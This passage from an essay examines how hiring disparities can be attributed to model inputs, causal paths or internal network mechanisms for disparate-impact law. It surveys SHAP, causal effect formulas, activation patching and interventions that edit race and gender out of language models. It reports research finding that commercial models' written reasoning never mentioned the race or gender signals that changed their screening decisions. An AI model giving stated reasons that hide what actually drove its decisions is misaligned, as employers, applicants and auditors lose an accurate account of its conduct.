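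*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists five choices that distinguish attribution methods, including what it means for an input to be absent. This choice alone can change the result. *The Explanation Game* (2019), whose examples include a system for hiring movers, found that Shapley-based methods gave significantly different attributions for the same case, even when calculated exactly. Two expert witnesses could therefore analyse the same network correctly and still disagree about which input mattered.

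### Correlated inputs and proxies

Attributing a disparity to an input is harder when inputs overlap. A proxy is an input that carries information about group membership, as a postcode can for race in a segregated city. If several proxies carry the same information, an analyst can attribute the disparity only to the ones the model uses or divide it among all of them.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set out the two standard definitions of v(S). In both, f is the model, x is the applicant, X is a random person from the population and E means an average:

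- observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages over people who share the applicant's values for S;
- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which keeps the applicant's values for S and draws the rest from the whole population, ignoring correlations.

The interventional version can test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. The observational version avoids this, but it can credit an input that the model never uses.

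Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, apply a similar distinction to disparities. Their interventional method requires running the model on altered inputs, while their observational method needs only a record of inputs and decisions. They measure disparity by how much a decision reveals about a person's group. In their examples, which have two equal-sized groups, this ranges from 0 bits (the decision reveals nothing about the group) to 1 bit (it fully reveals the group).

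In their first thought experiment, an admissions office has students' scores in two courses. The scores are always identical, and both depend partly on ability and partly on group membership. The office's model uses only the first score, which produces a disparity of half a bit. The interventional method attributes all of it to the first score, which correctly describes the mechanism. The observational method attributes a quarter of a bit to each score. Including the unused second score makes sense because the disparity returns if the office drops the first score and retrains its model on the second.

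Another of their examples shows why it isn't enough to check each input separately for a correlation with group membership. The second score measures only ability. The office subtracts it from the first score, which leaves only group membership, and the disparity rises to one bit. Both methods assign three quarters of a bit to the first score and a quarter to the second, although the second score on its own carries no information about a person's group.

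Contributions can also cancel out. Suppose the office admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other, so that both groups have the same admission rate. The observational method assigns zero to both inputs, while the interventional method assigns +0.5 to group membership and −0.5 to the score. A lawyer would probably call this intentional discrimination because the office uses group membership directly, but anyone who couldn't run the model would miss it because the overall rates are equal.

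For the first stage of a Title VII claim, the interventional method seems the better choice, because an input that a model ignores cannot have caused its decisions. The observational method is more useful at the third stage, as a warning that a proposed alternative may rely on another proxy. Claimants often can't choose between the methods. If they have only a record of applications and decisions, they can calculate what Dutta and colleagues call a "potential" contribution, and the employer can fairly reply that this doesn't prove causation.

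Begley and colleagues also showed that removing one input may achieve little. They retrained their income model so that its output no longer depended on the entry for sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one in more than 98% of test cases, and the disparity fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The share for sex dropped to zero, while the shares for marital status and relationship rose. If a court had identified sex as the responsible input and ordered its removal, the developer could have complied fully while barely changing the predictions or the disparity.

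*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of irrelevance that people often confuse. An input is functionally irrelevant if changing it never alters the model's output. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome across the population, which for group membership and a model's decisions means there is no disparity. Sex was irrelevant to the retrained model only in the functional sense.

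A share of zero doesn't guarantee that an input has no effect on the model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on an input whose interventional SHAP value is zero for every realistic case. This is possible because the method also evaluates the function on unrealistic cases, where the function's behaviour can cancel the input's effect. They showed that shuffling each column of the data independently before the calculation restores that guarantee. They also note that earlier researchers exploited the same weakness to disguise an unfair model as a fair one. This is a good reason not to accept a vendor's SHAP analysis without checking how the vendor calculated it. Even with this weakness, Begley and colleagues' shares would still add up to the true disparity.

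Sometimes the ranking changes without any manipulation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two correlated inputs are equally useful, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their ranking. It reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and describes audits for proxy discrimination in such cases as a coin flip.

That description holds only when the two inputs have similar effects. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with a correlation of 0.7, rankings reversed 53% of the time when the effects were equal, 19% when they differed by 0.1 and never when they differed by 0.2. Each ranking may be accurate for its own model, so a claimant who challenges one deployed model can still use that model's ranking. The instability matters more for the remedy, because the vendor's next version may rely on the other input. The researchers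 recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal inputs as tied, which in effect identifies a cluster of inputs as the cause.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods can be no better than random guessing as a guide to a model's behaviour. Their result covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained.

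The theorem also assumes that the inputs can take many values and that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near a particular case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement. Under these conditions, a test that uses attributions to detect how a model responds to small changes near that case may have no better chance of a correct detection than of a false alarm.

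Suppose a model scores applicants only on years of experience. The average score is 50, and an applicant with ten years scores 70. Completeness requires attributing +20 to experience. But one model's score might keep rising after ten years, while another's might peak at nine and already be falling at ten. Both models can have the same average and give this applicant 70, so you can't tell from the +20 whether an eleventh year would raise the score.

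This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell rejected applicants what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to that task and to finding irrelevant inputs that a model wrongly uses. It is less of a problem for dividing a disparity among inputs, because the theorem concerns a model's behaviour near one case, whereas a disparity adds up decisions across whole groups. The running example has two inputs with two values each, so an auditor can test all four kinds of applicant and learn how the screen treats each one. An employer who cited the theorem against every attribution of a disparity would be overstating it.

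Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. The advice is sensible for an auditor with access to the model, but it doesn't help a claimant without access.

The theorem leaves open what to give up, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats this as a choice about which mathematical properties an attribution method should keep. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and they keep linearity but drop completeness. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, for which the right attribution seems obvious, and build more complex models from these. This may be a good way to design explanations, but without completeness the shares no longer have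 to add up to the disparity, so a claimant in a disparity case loses one of the main reasons for using them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results. They count an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. SHAP explanations fail this test for decision trees in general but pass when the trees are shallow. A developer could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing that the model is simple, though a claimant could probably read the rule directly from a shallow tree. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes the same criticism of attribution methods in general.

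### When the inputs are words

So far, the inputs have been named fields on a form. A language model that reads a whole CV receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and no token is a criterion the way a diploma is. A career gap might be the difference between "2019" at the end of one job and "2022" at the start of the next, and neither date means much alone. Deleting "2019" doesn't remove the gap, and the missing date might lower the score for a different reason. The patterns of treatment and recovery alleged in *Mobley* could be spread over a whole page.

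Shapley values can still divide a score among tokens. A CV with 500 tokens has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible subsets, so the analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of them. Combining the results across applicants is harder. Begley and colleagues' method compares the same input in two groups, but the 57th token may be part of a job title in one CV and part of an address in another. Grouping identical words helps only a little, because "left" has different meanings in "left the company in 2019" and "left-handed".

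Averaging may lose information even when the units stay the same. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for a language model's internal features, or patterns of activity, by disabling features on 100 sentences. Attributions calculated for each sentence predicted the direction of the effects better than averages over many sentences did, but they were no better at ranking features by importance once the comparison included only features active in the sentence. The experiment didn't involve words as inputs or the selection of applicants, but it suggests that an average attribution can be a poor guide to individual cases.

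A more promising approach is to define the career gap as a concept and edit whole CVs to add or remove the gap while keeping everything else plausible. Anyone who can run the model can then compare its decisions. This tests a criterion that an employer would recognise, but the analyst has chosen it in advance. The model might respond only to gaps of more than two years, or to the short jobs that often come before them. The test can therefore show that gaps affect decisions, but not that "rejects people with gaps" describes the model accurately.

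The right description may also vary among applicants. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau et al., 2025) presents a tool that searches datasets for subgroups in which a disparity is unusually large or has a different cause. In one example, 78% of manual workers had health insurance, compared with 91% of people overall. Among non-natives, the figures were 65% and 84%. A hiring model could likewise disadvantage one group through career gaps in accountancy and through postcodes in warehouse work, and an average over all jobs would describe neither accurately.

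Even when the inputs are clearly named fields, Pan and colleagues object that dividing a disparity among them ignores how they affect one another. In the running example, a long career gap could make someone lose touch with the contacts who would have referred them.

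## The view that a causal path is the practice

If career gaps make people lose contacts who might have referred them, then gaps cause some of the missing referrals, and it is misleading to blame the two inputs separately. Suppose that in both groups 80% of applicants with a gap have no referral, compared with 40% of those without a gap. As before, half of group A and a quarter of group B have gaps. The firm now rejects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of group A and 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of group B. If the groups are the same size, Shapley values attribute 15 points of this disparity to gaps and 5 to referrals, even though the groups differ in referrals only because they differ in gaps.

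Researchers can avoid this by drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. A path is any sequence of arrows from group membership to the decision. In this version of the example, every path passes through career gaps, so gaps account for all 20 points.

### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

Group membership and a decision can be connected in three ways:

- On a direct path, the decision responds to group membership itself, or to a signal of it such as a name.
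- On an indirect path, group membership affects something else, such as schooling, which then affects the decision.
- On a spurious path, group membership has no effect on the decision, but the two share a common cause.

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) illustrates spurious disparity with an invented lawsuit. A company hires every applicant with a high level of education and nobody else. In this society, education makes people less religious, so the company hires non-believers and turns believers away. An expert witness applies the usual causal measures of discrimination and finds none, because neither religion nor any consequence of religion affects who gets a job. "Spurious" is a statistical term here, and the disparity is real.

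### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim derived a formula that divides a disparity exactly among the three kinds of path. It uses these symbols:

- X is group membership, which is x₁ for the disadvantaged group and x₀ for the advantaged group.
- y is the favourable decision.
- W stands for the mediators, the traits through which group membership affects the decision.
- Z stands for the common causes of group membership and the decision.
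- P(y | x₁) is the share of people in group x₁ who get the favourable decision.
- y[x₀] is the favourable decision in a hypothetical world where the person belongs to x₀ and has the mediators that would follow from that.
- y[x₀, W(x₁)] is the favourable decision when the decision-maker treats the person as a member of x₀ but the mediators stay as they would be in x₁.

The three effects are:

direct effect: DE = P(y[x₀, W(x₁)] | x₁) − P(y | x₁)

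indirect effect: IE = P(y[x₀, W(x₁)] | x₁) − P(y[x₀] | x₁)

spurious effect: SE = P(y[x₀] | x₁) − P(y | x₀)

The formula is then:

P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = SE + IE − DE

The direct effect has a minus sign because it measures what the disadvantaged group would gain if the decision-maker treated its members like the other group. Z doesn't appear in the formula, but it explains why SE may not be zero. Even if everyone belonged to x₀, the people actually in x₁ might do worse because of their different backgrounds. Combining the effects cancels the hypothetical terms, so the formula holds for any decision rule, including a neural network.

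In a simple example of the formula, 50% of group B and 30% of group A are qualified for a job, and a model treats otherwise similar people from the two groups slightly differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 30% | 50% |
| Accepted if qualified | 78% | 80% |
| Accepted if unqualified | 18% | 20% |
| Accepted overall | 36% | 50% |

The disparity is 14 points. If the model treated group A like group B, it would accept 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of group A, so the direct effect is 38 − 36 = 2 points. If group A also had group B's qualifications, the model would accept 50%, so the indirect effect is 38 − 50 = −12 points. Assuming no common causes, the spurious effect is zero, and the formula gives 0 − 12 − 2 = −14.

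### What a name swap measures

An auditor who swaps the names on the CVs in this example will find only the direct effect of two percentage points. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the model accepts 360 people from group A and 500 from group B. Giving group A's applicants names typical of group B raises the number accepted from 360 to 380. Changing names can't reduce the remaining shortfall of 120. The ratio of acceptance rates rises only from 0.72 to 0.76, which is still below four-fifths.

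A name-swap test therefore measures whether a model treats similar people differently, and that difference in treatment may account for only a small part of a disparate impact. A vendor's tool could pass the test perfectly and still have a ratio of 0.76.

The direct effect can be large. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, so the direct effect alone produced a Black-to-white callback ratio of 0.67.

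The opposite mistake is to infer from equal rates that a decision-maker treats everyone alike. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) examined 466,566 home-loan records from Washington State in 2016. Acceptance rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only 0.5 points. The paper estimated a direct effect of 3 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, but an indirect effect of 0.9 points and a spurious effect of 1.7 points in the other direction nearly cancelled it. The direct effect is not good evidence of bias by lenders, because the analysis included income and loan amount but not credit history. Any difference that arose through credit history would look like a direct effect.

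In the worked example, the groups' qualification rates differ by 20 points, and being qualified raises the chance of acceptance by 60 points, so the indirect effect is 12 points (0.2 × 60). The employer didn't create the difference in qualifications, but it did decide how much they would count. A claimant who names an indirect path still has to identify what the employer did at the end of it, usually by naming an input and its weight.

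### Paths that business necessity may justify

Whether the 12 points are lawful depends largely on what "qualified" means. If it means being able to do the job, the employer has a strong defence. If it means having a diploma that the job doesn't require, the 12 points are the kind of harm that *Griggs* prohibited.

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim have tried to build this distinction into the mathematics. Their *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) associates the direct path with intentional discrimination, and treats disparate impact as a question about which other paths the decision-maker can justify. Their *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires a path justified by business necessity to contribute exactly as much to the disparity in predictions as it does to the disparity in the real outcome being predicted. It requires every other path to contribute nothing to the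 disparity in predictions.

They tested the rule on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. They imagined that a court had permitted only differences arising from age and sex. The table gives the gaps between non-white and white defendants.

| Percentage points | Real outcome | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
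| Through past offences and current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

COMPAS failed on the direct path and on the path through criminal history, since neither figure was zero. It passed on the path through age and sex, because 3.8 was not significantly different from 3.2. The direct figure is questionable for the same reason as the mortgage figure. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, race was not among the tool's questions, so the 6 points probably came from answers missing from the dataset.

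The rule is clear, but it uses the real outcome as its standard. That is reasonable if the outcome is job performance and the employer measures it fairly. If the outcome is whether past recruiters hired someone, a model that reproduces their preferences along a permitted path will satisfy the rule. The rule also has no equivalent of Title VII's third stage, the less discriminatory alternative.

A cut-off can produce a larger disparity than the one in the underlying scores. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. Its new model scores applicants by gender alone and accepts anyone who had at least a 50% chance of being hired under the old system. It therefore rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

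The same thing can happen on an indirect path, even if the model ignores gender. Suppose it gives people with a doctorate a 60% chance and everyone else 10%, and that 70% of men and 50% of women have doctorates. The average scores are 45% for men and 35% for women, a gap of 10 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the company accepts exactly the people with doctorates, so the gap in acceptance rates is 20 points, twice the gap in average scores.

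Plečko and Bareinboim propose two standards for such cases. Under weak business necessity, the employer may justify the 10 points in the scores but not the 10 that the cut-off adds. Under strong business necessity, it may justify all 20. The weak standard seems closer to the purpose of disparate-impact law, because an employer can defend the use of doctorates without any particular reason for the cut-off. A claimant could also name the cut-off as the practice, since somebody chose it.

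### Why non-causal paths count

Many definitions of fairness ignore spurious paths. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a survey of such definitions, explains that the causal definitions permit these paths because they are not effects of race. That makes sense if the question is whether someone's race caused a rejection.

Pan and colleagues include non-causal paths because they want to explain the whole disparity. If a common cause produces part of the disparity, the effects along the causal paths alone will not add up to the total. They find every path that can create an association between group membership and the decision, whichever way its arrows point, and use Shapley values to divide the disparity among those paths. Where the direction of an arrow is unknown, they keep a path if it could create an association under at least one direction consistent with the data.

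They exclude paths that contain a collider, which is a variable with arrows pointing into it from both sides. For instance, group membership and talent might both affect whether someone reaches the interview stage. Talent can then differ between the groups among interviewees even if it doesn't among all applicants. An auditor who has data only on interviewees might therefore find a disparity, or miss one, because of how the employer selected them.

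Pan and colleagues' approach is better for a disparate-impact claim because claimants don't have to explain why the groups differ. In the lawsuit Zhang and Bareinboim describe, ignoring the spurious path would mean ignoring the company's entire hiring policy.

### What the estimates assume

To estimate a direct effect from records, an auditor compares people from the two groups who have the same mediators and common causes, then averages the differences. This requires a correct causal diagram and no hidden confounding, meaning no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables in the diagram. More data cannot replace these assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that records of what happened are almost never enough to determine what would have happened under different conditions. They also point out that a diagram's real assumptions are its missing arrows, since including an arrow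 assumes only that one variable might affect another, while omitting it assumes that there is definitely no effect.

The diagram can change the result considerably. Kohankhaki and colleagues also analysed census data in which white people were 10.4 points more likely than others to earn over $50,000 a year. They attributed 1.5 points to the direct path, 3.2 to indirect paths and 5.7 to spurious ones. In their diagram, race does not affect marital status. If race does affect people's chances of marrying, some of the 5.7 points belong to the indirect paths. The total would stay the same, but a court that cared about the type of path could reach a different verdict.

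Leaving out a mediator is a more basic problem. In the 14-point example, an auditor without data on qualifications would attribute all 14 points to the direct path and accuse the employer of treating similar people very differently. Hidden confounding can be just as misleading. Parental wealth, for example, might affect both an applicant's qualifications and other entries on the CV that the model rewards, and the auditor would then attribute the effect of those entries to qualifications.

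One response is to report a range instead of a single number. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds for all three effects when there is hidden confounding, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops another way to bound such quantities. Reporting a range is more honest, but a range from −3 to +8 points would not help a claimant who has the burden of proof.

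Learned models make part of this easier. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that nobody can calculate an individual's effect from observed data alone, because each person is observed in only one state. But an auditor who can run the model can have it score the same CV under two names, which shows the effect of the name without a causal diagram. The individual results may also reveal more than the average, since a direct effect of two points could mean that a new name would help 2% of group A, or that it would help 5% and harm 3%. The auditor still needs the causal assumptions for the earlier parts of each path, such as why the groups differ in qualifications.

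### The objection that nobody can change race or sex alone

All these effects depend on imagining a person with a different race or sex and everything else the same, or with only the consequences of that change also different. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this makes little sense. They focus on modularity, the assumption that someone could alter one arrow in a causal diagram without disturbing the others.

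Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, and arose overall because women had applied more often to competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department and treats that choice as a mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such patterns are part of what it means socially to be a woman, not effects of a separate physical trait. If so, there is no separate variable for sex that could be changed while these patterns stay fixed.

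Mossé and colleagues give an example closer to hiring. A CV might have the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. If an experimenter changes only the name, the degree is worded the same but may suggest something different about the applicant.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that comparing a person with a hypothetical counterpart of another race cannot detect discrimination at all. On this view, calling an act discrimination both describes and condemns it, so identifying discrimination requires a moral theory of what is fair and an account of what the group is. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the criticism to methods that permit some causal paths and forbid others, because they still begin by switching a person's race in a causal diagram.

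Some replies change what the experimenter is supposed to alter. Mossé and colleagues describe three: Greiner and Rubin (2011) alter the decision-maker's perception of race, Sen and Wasow (2016) alter one of the components that make up race, and Weinberger (2022) alters signals of race. These changes may solve the practical problem of designing an experiment, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discriminatory treatment.

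Mossé and colleagues prefer to keep race as a cause, but at a higher level of description. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red, and nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade. Similarly, changing someone's race in a model means changing the lower-level facts that make it up. The researcher has to list those facts, and others can dispute the list. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity in another way, by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. With these, the researcher leaves the causal relationships intact and works out what earlier circumstances would have had to be different.

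Mossé and colleagues defend causal language persuasively, but they concede much of the practical point. In the 14-point example, the division into 2 and 12 holds only if qualifications are separate from group membership. If the qualification were a degree from universities that group A rarely attends, someone could reasonably count it as part of what membership in group A means, and then all 14 points would be direct.

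The objection is less damaging to a disparate-impact claim than to a claim of intentional discrimination. For intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court's test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", and there the Court changed the employee's sex. A disparate-impact claimant can apply the same test to the employer's practice. Dropping a diploma requirement or removing an input from a model doesn't involve changing anyone's race. Researchers also apply the mathematics of direct and indirect effects inside neural networks, where the mediators are internal values that they can change.

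## The view that an internal mechanism is the practice

Someone with access to the network could identify the part that produces the rejections. In the running example, Shapley values divided the disparity equally between career gaps and missing referrals, although neither leads to a rejection without the other. A trained network might contain a single unit that becomes active only when an applicant has a career gap and no referral. That unit would match the firm's rule better than either input does.

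### What is inside a network

Most language models are transformers, whose standard parts Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A transformer first converts each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the final list determines the output. Two kinds of part do the adding:

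- An attention head moves information from one token to another. In "the nurse said that she", a head might bring information about "nurse" to "she".
- A neuron works on one token's list at a time. The more closely the list matches a pattern that the neuron acquired in training, the more strongly the neuron responds and the more it adds.

Researchers can separate each part's contribution because every part adds to the same list, but interpreting those contributions is harder. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

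For this reason, many researchers study directions, which are patterns spread across the whole list. To measure how strongly a direction is present, they multiply each number in the list by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For a list of only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

### Patching, ablation and the search for a circuit

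A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict something like gender from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that it affects the output. To test whether it does, they have to change the values and see if the output changes.

Activation patching does this by copying a value from one run of the network into another. An auditor of the firm's network could proceed as follows:

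1. Run the network on a CV with a career gap and no referral, and save the internal values.
2. Run it on the same CV with a referral added, and record the decision.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the first.
4. Compare the decisions from steps 2 and 3.

If the network has a unit that detects the combination, the unit might have a value of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Copying the 1 into the second run turns an acceptance into a rejection, which shows that the unit affects the decision.

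Ablation is a simpler method, in which the auditor disables the unit, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average, and sees what changes. This unit does all of the screening, so setting it to zero would eliminate the 30-point disparity only because the firm would then accept everyone. The auditor would still have learned that the firm needs to justify rejecting people who have both traits.

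The mathematics comes from the mediation analysis used for causal paths, with an internal unit as the mediator. For a unit z, the indirect effect is:

indirect effect of z = average over inputs u of [y(u, z′) / y(u) − 1]

Here y(u) is a measure of the network's output for input u, and z′ is the value the unit would have if the input were altered, for instance by changing a name. The indirect effect keeps the input the same and changes only the unit. An indirect effect of 0 means the unit passes on none of the change. The direct effect alters the input and holds the unit at its original value.

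Units often work together, so testing them one at a time can miss their joint effects. But even a small network with 144 attention heads has 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups, far too many to test. One shortcut is to rank the heads by their individual effects and take the highest. Another is a greedy search, which starts with the best single head and repeatedly adds whichever head increases the combined effect most. Finding ten heads this way takes at most 1,395 tests.

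Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of units, and the connections between them, that can reproduce a behaviour. They often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied these methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They measured bias by comparing the probabilities of two possible next words. A longer version of the work, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), gives this example:

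| Start of sentence | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Replacing "nurse" with "man" multiplies the ratio by about 94, so the total effect is about 93. To measure how much of such an effect passes through a single neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it has for "man". They did this with 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 occupations.

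The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and most of the important ones were at the very start of the network. The researchers tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "she" could refer to either person. Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of all of them, and the first six that a greedy search chose were in two middle layers. One head linked "she" to the nurse, and another linked it to the farmer.

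In the longer version, Vig and colleagues also found that some components amplified each other's effects. The direct and indirect effects still added up to roughly the total, which they considered surprising because the network isn't linear.

This was good evidence that researchers could trace a bias to a few parts of a model, at least a small one. But the bias was in which pronoun the model chose or how it finished a sentence, and nobody gained or lost anything as a result.

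In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the language model OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with multiple sclerosis. It made 94% of them female, compared with about 76% of real American patients. The researchers then copied values from the word "Male" in another sentence into a single middle layer. This patch had little effect at normal strength, but when they doubled it, every invented patient became male. Race was harder to change because several layers carried the information. Patching gender into hospital notes that didn't mention it could also alter the model's predictions of depression.

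In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights, represented race at particular tokens and layers in simulated university admissions and hiring decisions. Replacing each applicant's race information with an average worked best overall. Removing it entirely worked in admissions, but in hiring it eliminated the disparity by reducing the acceptance rate from 64% to zero, so that applicants of every group were rejected.

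### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

The most relevant experiment for employment is in Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate largely eliminated race and gender bias in simple hiring tests, but Karvonen and Marks suspected that the tests were too simple.

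They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. In the realistic versions, they added the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

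In the simple tests, the four open models showed less than 2 percentage points of racial bias. With the realistic details, differences in interview rates reached 12 points, even though the anti-bias instructions remained in the prompt. Mistral Small 24B's bias rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details and they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also required a top-10% candidate.

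Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity to see whether it was responsible, but the bias stayed about the same. This result differs from the audit by An and colleagues, in which Black men received lower scores than white men. Title VII protects all of these groups, but someone challenging a tool would need to test it as the employer used it, since changing the prompt can create or remove the bias.

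University affiliation was also a signal. When the researchers replaced the names on the CVs with membership of a university's alumni technology network, some open models favoured graduates of Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory.

None of this showed up in the models' written explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race and gender, had GPT-4o check them too, and found none. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and the signal never appeared in its reasoning. An employer therefore can't use a model's stated reasons to show that the model ignored race.

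To remove the bias from the inside, Karvonen and Marks first ran each open model on a separate set of invented scenarios that differed in race or gender. They averaged the internal values for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for race and another for gender. They then changed the model's values during the hiring test:

edited values = v − Σ (v·u − b) u

In this formula, v is the list of internal values, u is the race or gender direction, and v·u measures how strongly that direction is present. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The sum covers both directions, and the edit applies to every token in every layer.

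In the two-number example, suppose the white and Black groups average 3 and 1 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 2. An applicant with values (3, 1) has a measurement of 2.6 along that direction. The edit subtracts 0.6 times the direction, which changes the values to (2.64, 0.52) and the measurement to 2. Every other applicant also ends up at 2, so this measurement no longer distinguishes between the groups. Patterns at right angles to the race direction stay the same.

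After the edit, the remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliation, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions without using colleges. This helps rule out the possibility that the models simply preferred some universities for their prestige. Analyzing the inputs could identify the college as the cause, but couldn't show whether the model was responding to the college itself or to what it suggests about race.

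The edit did little harm to most of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the tests that had shown no bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks edited only the four open models, because the method requires access to internal values that the commercial companies don't give their customers. They also acknowledge that their tests lacked detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include.

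### How models represent a person's competence

A model could treat groups differently internally without this showing in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested this in two small Gemma models and Llama-3-8B.

They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They took the difference between the model's average internal values for the two sets as the direction for competence. A prompt's competence score is how far its internal values lie along that direction.

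The first test used questions that people might ask at work, 100 for each of 20 occupations. Adding a relevant occupation, such as "I am a developer" after a programming question, raised the score in nearly every field. Moving the internal values towards the expert end of the direction also made the answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary, so the direction did affect the output.

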